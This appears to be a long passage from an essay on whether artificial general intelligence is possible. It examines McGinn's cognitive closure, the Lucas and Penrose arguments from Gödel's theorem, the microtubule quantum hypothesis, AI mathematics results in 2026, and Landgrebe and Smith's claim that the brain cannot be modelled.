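McGinn could answer that microscopes and notebooks don't give people new kinds of concept. But mathematics might. McGinn writes that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection, and that a mind that could think about brains and experiences in the same way might solve the problem easily. People already use mathematics to describe things that work like nothing in everyday life, such as quantum states, which physicists represent with complex numbers whose squared magnitudes give the probability of each result. So people may already have the beginnings of what McGinn thinks they would need.

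### Whether the argument applies to intelligence

McGinn's argument doesn't work for abilities such as reasoning and planning, because researchers can study them without relying on introspection. Chess players may not be able to say how they found a good move, but researchers can watch them choose moves, time their decisions, vary the positions, and study which brain injuries make people worse at the game.

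The step about inference counts in favour of our being able to understand intelligence. It relies on McGinn's principle that "Everything physical has a purely physical explanation." A chess move ends with a hand moving a piece of wood, so it should have a physical explanation too. McGinn thinks brain science can provide explanations of this kind. He also writes that we are good at explaining actions by beliefs and desires, and "not entirely out of our depth" with theories of language, although he regards both as more complex than consciousness.

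Kriegel's requirement is also easier to meet for intelligence than for conscious experience. People know roughly what would solve the problem of intelligence, namely an account of the brain's mechanisms detailed enough for someone to build a machine with the same abilities. Nobody can be as specific about what would explain the experience of smelling a rose.

For McGinn's argument to apply to intelligence, some necessary part of intelligence would have to be closed to us. Consciousness could be that part if it steered behaviour in a way that nothing else could. But his step about inference assumes that scientists don't need consciousness to explain what they observe in the brain. Extending his argument this way would therefore mean giving up one of the steps that made consciousness look closed.

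Meaning is a more promising candidate. McGinn later added it to his list of closed problems, along with free will, the self and knowledge. Philosophers have long struggled to explain how something in a brain can be about Paris, and a mind has to be able to think about Paris to plan a trip there. But someone building an intelligent machine may not need that explanation. Engineers have made navigation systems that keep track of streets and plan routes through them without first explaining how a piece of data can be about a street.

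McGinn reports a more direct suggestion from Chomsky, that the causes of behaviour might necessarily remain mysterious to human investigators, though McGinn considers consciousness a different level of mystery. If this only means that nobody could explain why someone makes one remark rather than another, it doesn't prevent people from building AGI, because they need to understand only the architecture of intelligence.

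Fodor also worried about general thinking. The parts of the mind that handle vision can use a limited range of information, but someone deciding whether to trust a plumber might draw on anything from the price of copper to a cousin's divorce. Collins, discussing Fodor's argument, writes that the less restricted the information is, the less we understand how a computation could handle it. That researchers don't understand this doesn't mean they never could. *On Fodor's Problem* proposes dividing the puzzle into the flexibility of thought, its creativity and its ability to find the best explanation, and tackling each separately. It grants that a full solution would need a worked-out computational model of the mind. Large language models now answer questions on almost any subject, so some computations can draw on a very wide range of information, even if nobody fully understands how they do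 it.

None of these arguments shows that intelligence is closed to us. The most serious doubts are Chomsky's suggestion about the causes of behaviour and Fodor's worry about general thinking, but neither is a proof.

### Opaque neural networks

In *The Boundaries of Cognitive Closure*, Danil Kutnyy argues that artificial neural networks give new support to McGinn's view. These networks are made of simple units, called artificial neurons, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Kutnyy's example is a small network that sorts pictures into 100 categories. One of its neurons may receive thousands of inputs and respond to a mixture of edges, colours and textures that has no name. Kutnyy reasons that if people struggle to say what one artificial neuron does, they have little hope of understanding a biological neuron, which is far more complicated, and even less hope of understanding consciousness.

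Kutnyy's example is more relevant to intelligence than to consciousness, because sorting pictures is an ability that doesn't require the network to experience anything. But his argument is very different from McGinn's. Kutnyy thinks neural networks may be too complex for people to understand, whereas McGinn writes that complexity is not the trouble with P, and that the explanation of consciousness might turn out to be quite simple.

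Researchers have the concepts needed to understand an artificial neuron. They can read the strength of every connection in a network, and the calculation is mostly multiplication and addition. But they often lack a short description of what the whole calculation achieves. This is evidence that a trained network may have no such description, which is a separate worry from closure. Kutnyy also appeals to the "personbyte", César Hidalgo's name for the limited amount of knowledge that one person can handle. Teams and computers can handle more, and researchers have used both to make some progress in understanding the inner workings of language models.

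Kutnyy's examples are better evidence that people can make things work without understanding them, as brewers did with yeast. His network sorts pictures whether or not anyone can explain its units, and he mentions biologists who made a minimal living cell without knowing what many of its genes did.

### What closure would leave open

McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some kinds of mind could solve it but others can't, as with arithmetic, which people can do but armadillos can't. A problem is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. He thinks most closed problems are only relatively closed, though he would not be surprised if the problem of consciousness were absolutely closed.

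Even absolute closure would block only the routes to AGI that depend on understanding intelligence. Evolution produced human brains without using any concepts, and neither training a system nor copying a brain requires anyone to have the missing concept.

If the closure were relative, an AI scientist might be able to work out the theory for us. But greater intelligence might not be enough. McGinn predicts that our descendants will still be baffled by consciousness, however large their brains become, if they go on forming concepts from perception and introspection. By the same reasoning, an AI system that learned its concepts from human writing might have the same blind spots as we do. To avoid them, it would have to form concepts in some other way. If Fodor is right about finite systems, it would still have blind spots, but they might be different from ours.

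People could still use a theory of intelligence that they couldn't understand. An AI scientist could turn it into a design, and people could build the machine and see whether it worked. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which Boudry mentions in The Conversation, a computer answers the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything with 42, and nobody knows what to do with it. The theory would be more useful than that answer. It would be harder to use the theory to make a superintelligence safe, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope people could do with a mature science of intelligence, because people would have to trust safety arguments that they couldn't follow.

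## The argument from Gödel's theorem that human reasoning is not computable

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that human reasoning can do things no computer can. If they were right, an ordinary computer could never match everything the human mind does, whether it ran a trained system or a copy of a brain.

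### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms, or starting assumptions, and rules of inference, exact enough that a computer could check whether a list of steps is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic has some true statement about whole numbers that it cannot prove.

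Gödel gave a code number to every statement and every proof in such a system, F. The claim that a list of steps proves a statement then becomes a claim about two numbers, which can be checked in F by calculation, much like the claim that 7 divides 91. Gödel used the code to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, which in effect means "F contains no proof of this sentence".

Suppose F contained a proof of G. The proof's code number could then be checked within F, so F would also prove that G has a proof. That is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

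The condition "if F is consistent" is needed because, in standard logic, a single contradiction lets a system prove every statement. An inconsistent F would therefore prove G, which would make G false. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, also sets out Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This follows from the first theorem. Basic arithmetic is enough to prove "if F is consistent, then G", so if F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which no consistent F can do.

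### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from the first theorem that minds are not machines. His argument runs as follows.

1. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. A machine that matched a human mind could do arithmetic, and F would be consistent. (Lucas assumes here that the mind is consistent.)
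3. By Gödel's theorem, the machine cannot prove F's sentence G.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. (Lucas assumes here that the person can know F is consistent.)
5. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

Programmers could add G to the machine's assumptions, but the enlarged machine would have a new unprovable sentence. The same is true of a machine that keeps adding such sentences automatically, because it must generate them by a finite rule.

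Alan Turing had already objected that outdoing one machine is a petty triumph, since another machine could answer the question that the first could not. Lucas replied that he only had to show that minds and machines are different. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then finds something that machine can't do.

### Can people know that they are consistent?

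The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* credits Hilary Putnam with two objections. The first denies step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows a person only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. If F is a correct model of that person's own mind, this means knowing that their own reasoning is consistent. The second objection, which Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation, denies step 2 on the grounds that people may be machines, but inconsistent ones.

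Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes "rather than set policies". He said that people drop a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. But Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until mathematicians found contradictions in it. The people who had accepted it did not assert that 2 + 2 = 5, so a person's reasoning can contain a hidden contradiction and still look normal.

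Lucas also thought that people can reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds, and that they have to assume it to think at all. But an unavoidable assumption can still be false, as noted in the encyclopedia. And if informal grounds are good enough for people, a machine could use them too. After years of work without finding a contradiction, it could conclude that it was very probably consistent. Gödel's second theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a proof of consistency from inside the system.

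In 1962 the philosopher C. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't show that other people have a mental power that Lucas lacked. Being unable to assert a sentence about oneself may be a much smaller defect than Lucas supposed.

Benacerraf's *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003, first published in 1967) argues that Lucas uses "prove" in two senses. Neither the machine nor Lucas can derive G from the machine's axioms by its rules. Lucas might be able to prove G informally from outside the system, but Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a machine doing the same. Benacerraf adds that no theorem about formal systems has consequences for minds without some philosophical premise to connect the two. Lucas accepted this last point in his rejoinder, *Satan stultified* (2003).

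According to the encyclopedia, Benacerraf thought Lucas had established at most that either no formal system captures everything people can do in arithmetic, or one does and people cannot understand its specification. A formal description of a brain might be so complicated that nobody could construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could probably help write the sentence down, but finding out whether it is true is harder, because they would need to know that the system is consistent.

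Gödel had reached a similar conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are "absolutely unsolvable". Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but Gödel claimed to have established only that one or the other is true. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who thought even this claim went too far, because it isn't clear what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

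### Penrose's first argument

Penrose revived the argument in two books, and made his fullest case in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He calls a system sound if it proves only true statements. He first concludes that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm they could know to be sound.

Chalmers (1995) accepts this conclusion in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* but sees no threat to AI in it, because the algorithm in a mathematician's brain might be sound even though nobody could tell it was. Penrose argues that people could inspect the algorithm's axioms and rules and see that each was valid. Chalmers replies that a simulated brain would not look like a neat list of axioms. Logicians can rewrite any such program as axioms and rules, but the rules might be as hard to understand as the brain.

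In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) called the unknowable algorithm far-fetched, though not logically impossible, because it would have to handle problems that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our ancestors had no use for such an ability. Penrose thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computable. But someone who believes the brain is a computer can give nearly the same explanation, in which natural selection favoured a general, computable ability to learn, and advanced mathematics was a by-product.

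Penrose argues that if engineers built the algorithm instead, they would know the procedures that produced it and could use them to work out the corresponding formal system. The developers of today's language models are in roughly this position, but they can't tell from the training procedure whether all the mathematics a model produces is true.

### Penrose's revised argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which Chalmers found more interesting and said most commentators had missed. It doesn't require anyone to inspect the algorithm.

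1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof available to human mathematicians. Penrose shortens this to "I am F".
2. These methods are sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F". (Penrose assumes here that human mathematicians are sound and can know it.)
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. A mathematician has just derived that sentence from the assumption "I am F", and F′ is supposed to include everything a mathematician could derive from it.
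6. This is a contradiction, so the mathematician is not F. The same argument works for any other formal system.

Step 2 requires people to know for certain that they are sound, and Chalmers denies that they can. He adapted a result by the logician Martin Löb to show that this knowledge leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that people are computers. The contradiction arises for a reasoner who knows what she believes, can draw ordinary logical conclusions, and is certain that she is consistent. She considers a sentence S that means "I do not believe S".

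If she believed S, she would believe that she doesn't believe it, because that is what S means. She would also believe that she does, because she knows her own beliefs, so she would be inconsistent. She can work this out, and since she is certain she is consistent, she concludes that she doesn't believe S. But that conclusion is S, so she now believes S and has contradicted herself. Chalmers infers that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption, and that people may well be sound but can't be certain of it.

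Penrose answers by restricting the reasoner to claims that a particular computation will never stop, such as a search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. He imagines a reasoner that gets every claim of this kind right. It can safely trust itself because Chalmers's sentence S is not such a claim, so the reasoner never has to assert it.

This shows that trusting oneself need not lead to a contradiction. But Penrose's imaginary reasoner is not a computer, and he stipulates that it has all the right answers. The restriction wouldn't keep a computer from contradicting itself, because its Gödel sentence is equivalent to the claim that a search for a certain proof will never stop. So a reasoner that could establish its own soundness and draw the consequences could not be a computer. Penrose hasn't shown that people can do this, rather than just trusting their methods because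 those methods have worked well so far.

### Mistakes in mathematics

Mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this case against Penrose. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument is about what human understanding could achieve in principle. He accepted that real mathematicians might be computers that fall short of an uncomputable ideal, but asked how a computer could aim at such an ideal.

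A computer that can revise its answers can eventually give the right answer to questions that no computer can always answer correctly at the first attempt. One such question is whether a given program will run forever. The computer answers yes, starts running the program, and changes its answer to no if the program stops. Its final answer will be right for every program, but nobody can tell in general whether a "yes" is final. Putnam and E. Mark Gold analysed machines of this sort in 1965. Lucas claimed that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a fallible machine that corrected itself, but the theorem is about systems that never withdraw what they have proved.

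Feferman found several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, most of them about different versions of consistency. Penrose accepted the corrections, and both men thought his main argument was unaffected. Feferman's broader criticism is more damaging because he shares Penrose's conclusion. He thinks a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible and agrees that mathematicians rely on understanding when they look for proofs, but he says the argument from Gödel's theorem did nothing to strengthen his conviction.

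He objects in particular to Penrose's view that people recognise a system as sound by grasping the mathematical objects it describes. Logicians can sometimes gain confidence in a system without direct insight into infinite sets, by showing that it is consistent if a simpler, more trustworthy system is consistent.

### Quantum events in the brain

Penrose believes the brain is physical, so if human understanding isn't computable, some physical process in the brain must be non-computable too. The Church-Turing thesis doesn't rule this out, but Penrose doesn't think present physics contains such a process, so he proposes new physics.

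In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, and a measurement leaves only one of them. Penrose thinks the standard account of this change is incomplete. He proposes that superposed arrangements of matter correspond to slightly different shapes of space-time. This makes the superposition unstable, and after a while only one arrangement remains. Penrose calls this objective reduction, and he suspects that no computer could simulate how that arrangement is selected.

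Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process occurs in microtubules, tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape. Microtubules are made of a protein called tubulin, which can switch between different shapes. They suggest that large numbers of these proteins enter a superposition of shapes together. In their account, when the superposition involves enough mass, it collapses to one set of shapes, and this changes the strength of connections among thousands of neurons at once.

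Penrose acknowledges that nobody has found the new theory, and he calls his reasons for expecting it to be uncomputable "far from conclusive". In a closely related proposal by other physicists, the selection is random. Random selection wouldn't help his argument, because adding a random number generator to a computer doesn't give it any insight into mathematics. The selection would somehow have to help people recognise mathematical truths.

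Penrose also accepts that his argument works equally well against imaginary machines that can solve the halting problem, and against more powerful machines built on top of those. The new physics would therefore have to go beyond all of these machines, not just beyond computers. Since the argument rules out so many precise theories of understanding, whether or not a computer could run them, its assumption that people know their own reasoning is sound is more likely to be wrong.

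The physical proposal has problems too. Superpositions break down when they interact with their surroundings, a process called decoherence, and such interactions are hard to avoid in a warm, wet brain. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes involved in thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long.

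Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. When they repeated his calculation with their own assumptions, they got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is up to a billion times longer than Tegmark's figure, but still at least ten times too short. They argued that ordered water and electric charges around the microtubules could protect the superposition for longer, but this was theoretical and had not been measured in a living brain.

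Experiments have since tested parts of the theory. In 2024 Michael Wiest and colleagues reported that rats took about a minute longer to pass out under an anaesthetic if they had first received a drug that stabilises microtubules. Wiest argued in a 2025 review that findings like this support the quantum theory. Such findings are some evidence that anaesthetics act on microtubules. But microtubules also transport materials inside cells, so the drug could have delayed unconsciousness without any superposition.

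Physicists in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy tested a different part of the theory by looking for the faint radiation that the simplest model of gravity-related reduction predicts. In 2021 they reported results that rule out this model, though more complicated versions remain possible.

A direct test would have to detect superposed tubulin shapes in a living neuron and show that they affect when it fires. Even that would not establish Penrose's main claim, because a computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, although it may take an impractically long time. Someone would still have to show that the selection itself was uncomputable.

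### What Penrose's view would mean for AGI

Penrose thinks that intelligence is accessible to science. The Gifford Archives summarise his position as the view that science can explain consciousness but doesn't yet have the tools. McGinn, by contrast, thinks people could never grasp the explanation, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can model the brain mathematically. If Penrose is right, AGI will never run on ordinary computers, but AGI of some kind could follow once physicists had found the new theory and engineers had built a device that used it. Its timing would depend on a revolution in physics, which nobody knows how to forecast.

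Lucas's position leaves even more room for AGI. He wrote that his argument "set no limits to scientific enquiry". He also accepted that a sufficiently complex artificial system might begin to have a mind of its own and answer its own Gödel question correctly. He would no longer have called such a system a machine, but the label doesn't affect a forecast of AGI.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person says or writes in a lifetime is finite, so some computer program could produce all of it. Penrose replied that a program with a stored answer to every possible question would be hopelessly large, and that whoever supplied the answers would need to understand mathematics. That is a fair reply about stored answers, but a program can also work answers out, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show how well a program of practical size could do this.

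### AI mathematics in 2026

Penrose predicted that sufficiently sensitive questioning would in most cases reveal when a computer lacked genuine understanding. *Shadows of the Mind* includes an imaginary conversation with a robot mathematician, and Penrose wrote in 1996 that he didn't believe a computer could achieve such fluent and intelligent-sounding dialogue.

AI systems have since become very good at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best system solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, and then solved the one problem that no AI had managed. In October OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that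 it was publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

These systems run on digital computers, so the methods that produced their results are computable. This is strong evidence against Penrose's prediction. A defender could reply that the understanding came from the human mathematicians whose work the systems trained on, as it would with a table of stored answers. This reply is less convincing for problems that no human had solved.

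The results don't refute the argument from Gödel's theorem itself. Every proof that Lean accepts is a proof in a formal system, and a computer with unlimited time could find it by checking all possible proofs in order. Penrose claims that human understanding goes beyond any such system, so proofs inside one can't test his claim. An AI system can also explain why a formal system's Gödel sentence is true if that formal system is consistent, but nobody disputes that computers can prove this conditional statement.

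Human mathematics rarely tests the claim either. Feferman reports that most everyday mathematics fits into relatively weak formal systems, and that a system at least as secure as ordinary arithmetic appears to be enough for all the mathematics science uses. Chalmers similarly thinks Penrose's argument has force only for unusual methods at the outer limits of mathematics. Even if people have an uncomputable ability, an AI system without it could still do nearly all of their mathematical work.

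## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that the brain cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think AGI is impossible even if Penrose was wrong to think that the brain does something no computer can do. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) they accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but argue that nobody will ever have a mathematical model of it that is good enough for a computer to run. Their publisher says the core argument is unchanged in the second edition (2025), and they defended it again in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a paper dated 9 October 2026.

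### From complexity to impossibility

In outline, they reason like this.

1. AGI would need technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how it behaves.
4. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
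5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate them in software, and AGI is impossible.

Step 2 matters most for today's AI, because developers who train a system don't set out to model the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reject other approaches partly because every AI program is itself a mathematical model, and they think no mathematical model can deal with a complex world as well as people do.

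Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They call something a logic system if explicit equations capture its behaviour, and even a very complicated machine can be one. Jonathan Simon's *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023) lists seven features they attribute to complex systems. The system's parts and boundaries change over time, and different parts interact in different ways. All four fundamental forces of physics act in it together. It has a reliable source of energy, so it doesn't generally settle into equilibrium, and its relationship with its surroundings keeps changing. It is also chaotic and "non-ergodic". Simon's examples are the weather and the stock market. He thinks it is debatable how chaotic a healthy brain is, but he puts more weight on other objections.

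Landgrebe and Smith think a model of part of the brain wouldn't be enough, because intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system. They point out that drugs and neurological diseases affect only some of the brain's processes and still impair thinking. This shows that interfering with a brain can make it work worse, but not that intelligence needs every part, since people who lose their sight can still plan a holiday.

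In an earlier version of the argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith claimed that AGI would have to emulate human dialogue, and that no program can do this because nobody can model dialogue mathematically. Large language models have made this harder to believe. The October paper describes them as partial models that get syntax mostly correct. This understates their ability, since they can also answer follow-up questions about a tenancy agreement.

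### Ergodicity

The October paper relies most on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one example of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. For instance, the average roll of a fair die will be close to 3.5 whether one person rolls ten thousand times or ten thousand people roll once each.

If X(t) is the quantity of interest at time t, and E[X] is its average across all the ways the process could go, then an ergodic process satisfies

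(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

The left-hand side is the average over time for a single run of the process. In a non-ergodic process, that average either doesn't converge or converges to something other than E[X].

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who has written about ergodicity in economics. Suppose each player starts with £100 and tosses a fair coin every round. Heads multiplies the player's money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average across all the players grows by 5 per cent a round, because

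½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails. One head and one tail multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is the same as multiplying it by √0.9, or about 0.949, in each of two rounds. So a typical player loses about 5 per cent of their money a round.

After 100 rounds, players have about £13,000 on average, but someone who has tossed 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 pence. A few extremely lucky players raise the average, so anyone who knew only that figure would advise everybody to play, even though about six players in seven have lost money.

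The gamble shows that an average can be a very poor guide to what will happen to one person. But a coin and two multiplications model the gamble completely, so it doesn't illustrate something that nobody can model. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Still, if people can model some non-ergodic processes perfectly, non-ergodicity alone can't make the brain impossible to model.

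### Training error and error in use

Landgrebe and Smith use ergodicity to argue that AI systems can't learn to deal with the real world from past data. They start from the standard mathematics of machine learning. Suppose a system f has seen n training examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and that ℓ measures how bad each mistake is. The training error is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

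What people care about is the error in use, meaning the average over all the cases the system might meet:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Developers can calculate the training error, but they can only estimate the error in use. They usually expect the two to be close because the training examples and the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case occur equally often in both and have the same answers. A system trained on 2019 records to predict traffic would have done well that December but badly in April 2020, when many people were staying at home.

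Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution is always changing and nobody can collect an adequate sample of it. A low training error would then not guarantee that the system will perform well later.

This confuses non-ergodic processes with processes whose distributions change. Machine learning has difficulty with changing distributions, but a process can be non-ergodic without changing in that way. Suppose a factory makes some coins that land heads 90 per cent of the time and others that land heads 10 per cent of the time, and posts one coin at random to each customer. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run average for any one coin is 90 or 10 per cent, whereas the average across customers could be 50. But after a dozen tosses, a customer can be fairly sure which coin they have and can predict its tosses well from then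 on.

Distributions do change, so the worry about guarantees is reasonable. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make failure certain. Most people who learned to drive in Leeds manage in Naples traffic, though nothing guarantees that they will.

### Whether the same argument applies to people

A person also learns from a limited sample of a changing world. People who grew up before computers have learned to use smartphones, although their childhoods included no examples of smartphone use. If the argument about training error showed that a learner can't cope with new situations, it would show that people can't either.

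Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But evolution prepared the brain for hundreds of millions of years, and most people then spend a long childhood learning. The reply also describes an ability without explaining why only a brain could have it. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, asks whether people are supposed to have some "mysterious, vitalistic ability" that machines can't have. Landgrebe and Smith can't say yes, because they describe their position as a version of strict materialism.

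Simon also points out that individual people don't obviously cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and that the best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. He argues that if using such models counts as coping, then a machine can cope in the same way, and if it doesn't, then people don't cope and an AGI wouldn't have to.

Rapaport goes further and argues that a mind needs an incomplete model of the world. He quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote that anyone who tried to take account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act. A shopper choosing a melon needs to know whether it is ripe, and knowing where each of its molecules was would only slow the shopper down.

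Landgrebe and Smith deny that they require perfection. In the book they ask for "adequate" models, which Simon explains as models accurate enough for the task. This standard is more reasonable than Rapaport suggests, but it makes their argument harder to complete, because they have to show that no model could ever be accurate enough to do what people do, and people get by with rough guesses. In a passage Rapaport quotes, they say that self-driving cars need the reliability a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers have never had that, and Rapaport thinks the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents.

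The October paper adds that much human behaviour depends on practical intelligence that operates unconsciously, and that nobody could ever provide training data for it. People can't write down everything they know about riding a bicycle, but a robot can produce some data by trying to ride one, even if it falls off.

### Whether a computer could simulate any physical system

Some people who think AGI is possible appeal to a theorem about neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes, given enough units. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, a big enough network could represent it.

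Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem proves only that a suitable network exists. Training might never find it, real situations might fall outside the range, and the world may change so much that there is no fixed function to find. They are right that the theorem doesn't prove AGI possible. But it does remove one reason for thinking AGI impossible, and they accept that neural networks aren't held back by a lack of representational capacity.

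A second reply comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch, who later argued that AGI must be possible, proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a quantum computer that could. If he is right and the brain is a finite physical system, it seems to follow that a computer could simulate it.

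Landgrebe and Smith correctly note that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They argue that it wouldn't help even if it were correct, because a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They claim that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state, though they say explicitly that they don't regard a complex system as uncomputable once both are known.

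This is a good argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but a much weaker one against a coarser copy. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a simulation of neurons and their connections might be enough, and nobody has shown that thinking depends on the exact position of every molecule. Rapaport gives the example of a hot-air balloonist, who needs to know about the gas in the balloon but would only be distracted by knowing what each atom was doing.

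They also claim that even an exact simulation of one brain would fail, because it would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and wouldn't predict an open environment. But a living person also follows only one path and can't predict an open environment. If a machine did everything a particular accountant does, including learning a new job when her firm closed, it wouldn't matter that it predicted interest rates no better than she did.

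Simon makes a related distinction between copying one particular system and building another system of the same type. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an AGI would need human-level intelligence but wouldn't have to copy any particular person. Simon acknowledges that someone still has to show that building such a system is possible.

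In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith say that a computer can at best partially emulate the mind, the way a forecast emulates the weather. Simon's distinction explains why this might be good enough. A forecast can be wrong about whether it will rain in Cardiff on Tuesday and still represent rain realistically.

### Building what nobody can predict

According to step 3, engineers need a model that predicts a system's behaviour before they can emulate it. But people often build things whose behaviour they can't fully predict. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of things too complex for a full mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers, both of which people have built. Developers of large language models also can't predict everything their systems will write, and learn much of it by running them.

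Simon adds that computers can already run systems with many of the seven features. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off and can produce very complex patterns. A neural network's connections change during training, and small differences can change how the training proceeds. Landgrebe and Smith have answered that such programs only produce output that resembles that of a complex system. That may be true, but an AGI would only have to produce the right output, since Chalmers's definition of intelligence, like most forecasts, concerns what a system does.

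In *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten wasn't convinced that AGI is impossible, and regarded two of the book's main assumptions, about what computers can emulate and what mathematics can model, as open questions. But the reviewer suggested that the argument might show that nobody can formally guarantee that an intelligent system is safe. This use of the argument is more plausible, because a safety guarantee requires someone to predict what the system will do.

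### Impossible or very difficult

Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is impossible, not just beyond today's technology. They compare it to a perpetual motion machine, and in their book they mainly use "impossible" for things that mathematics rules out, such as a program that solves the halting problem. Rapaport objects that they offer no proof about models of complex systems comparable to Turing's proof about the halting problem. He says they show only that nobody currently knows how to build such models, and then conclude that nobody ever could.

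Landgrebe and Smith argue that modelling the brain would require a bigger advance in mathematics than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought no such advance was possible. This argument is not a proof, though the physicists' opinions are evidence that the problem is very hard. But Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, and their descendants invented it.

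An approximation might also work in place of new mathematics. Astronomers have no exact general solution for the motion of three bodies that attract each other by gravity, a far simpler system than a brain. Simon mentions NASA's DART mission, which deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid, as a sign that people can often find a good enough approximation when they really want one. Spacecraft are much more predictable than people, so the example doesn't show that brains can be approximated well enough, but it does show that the lack of an exact solution is a poor reason to expect failure.

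The October paper seems to make a weaker claim than the book. In 2022 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that the obstacle was not a shortcoming of data, hardware, software or human brains. In 2026 they write of the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, and say they don't think the human mind can create mathematics that fully captures complex systems. This is close to McGinn's idea of cognitive closure, applied to mathematics instead of consciousness. They still conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but a limit on what people can do in practice doesn't support a claim about every possible machine.

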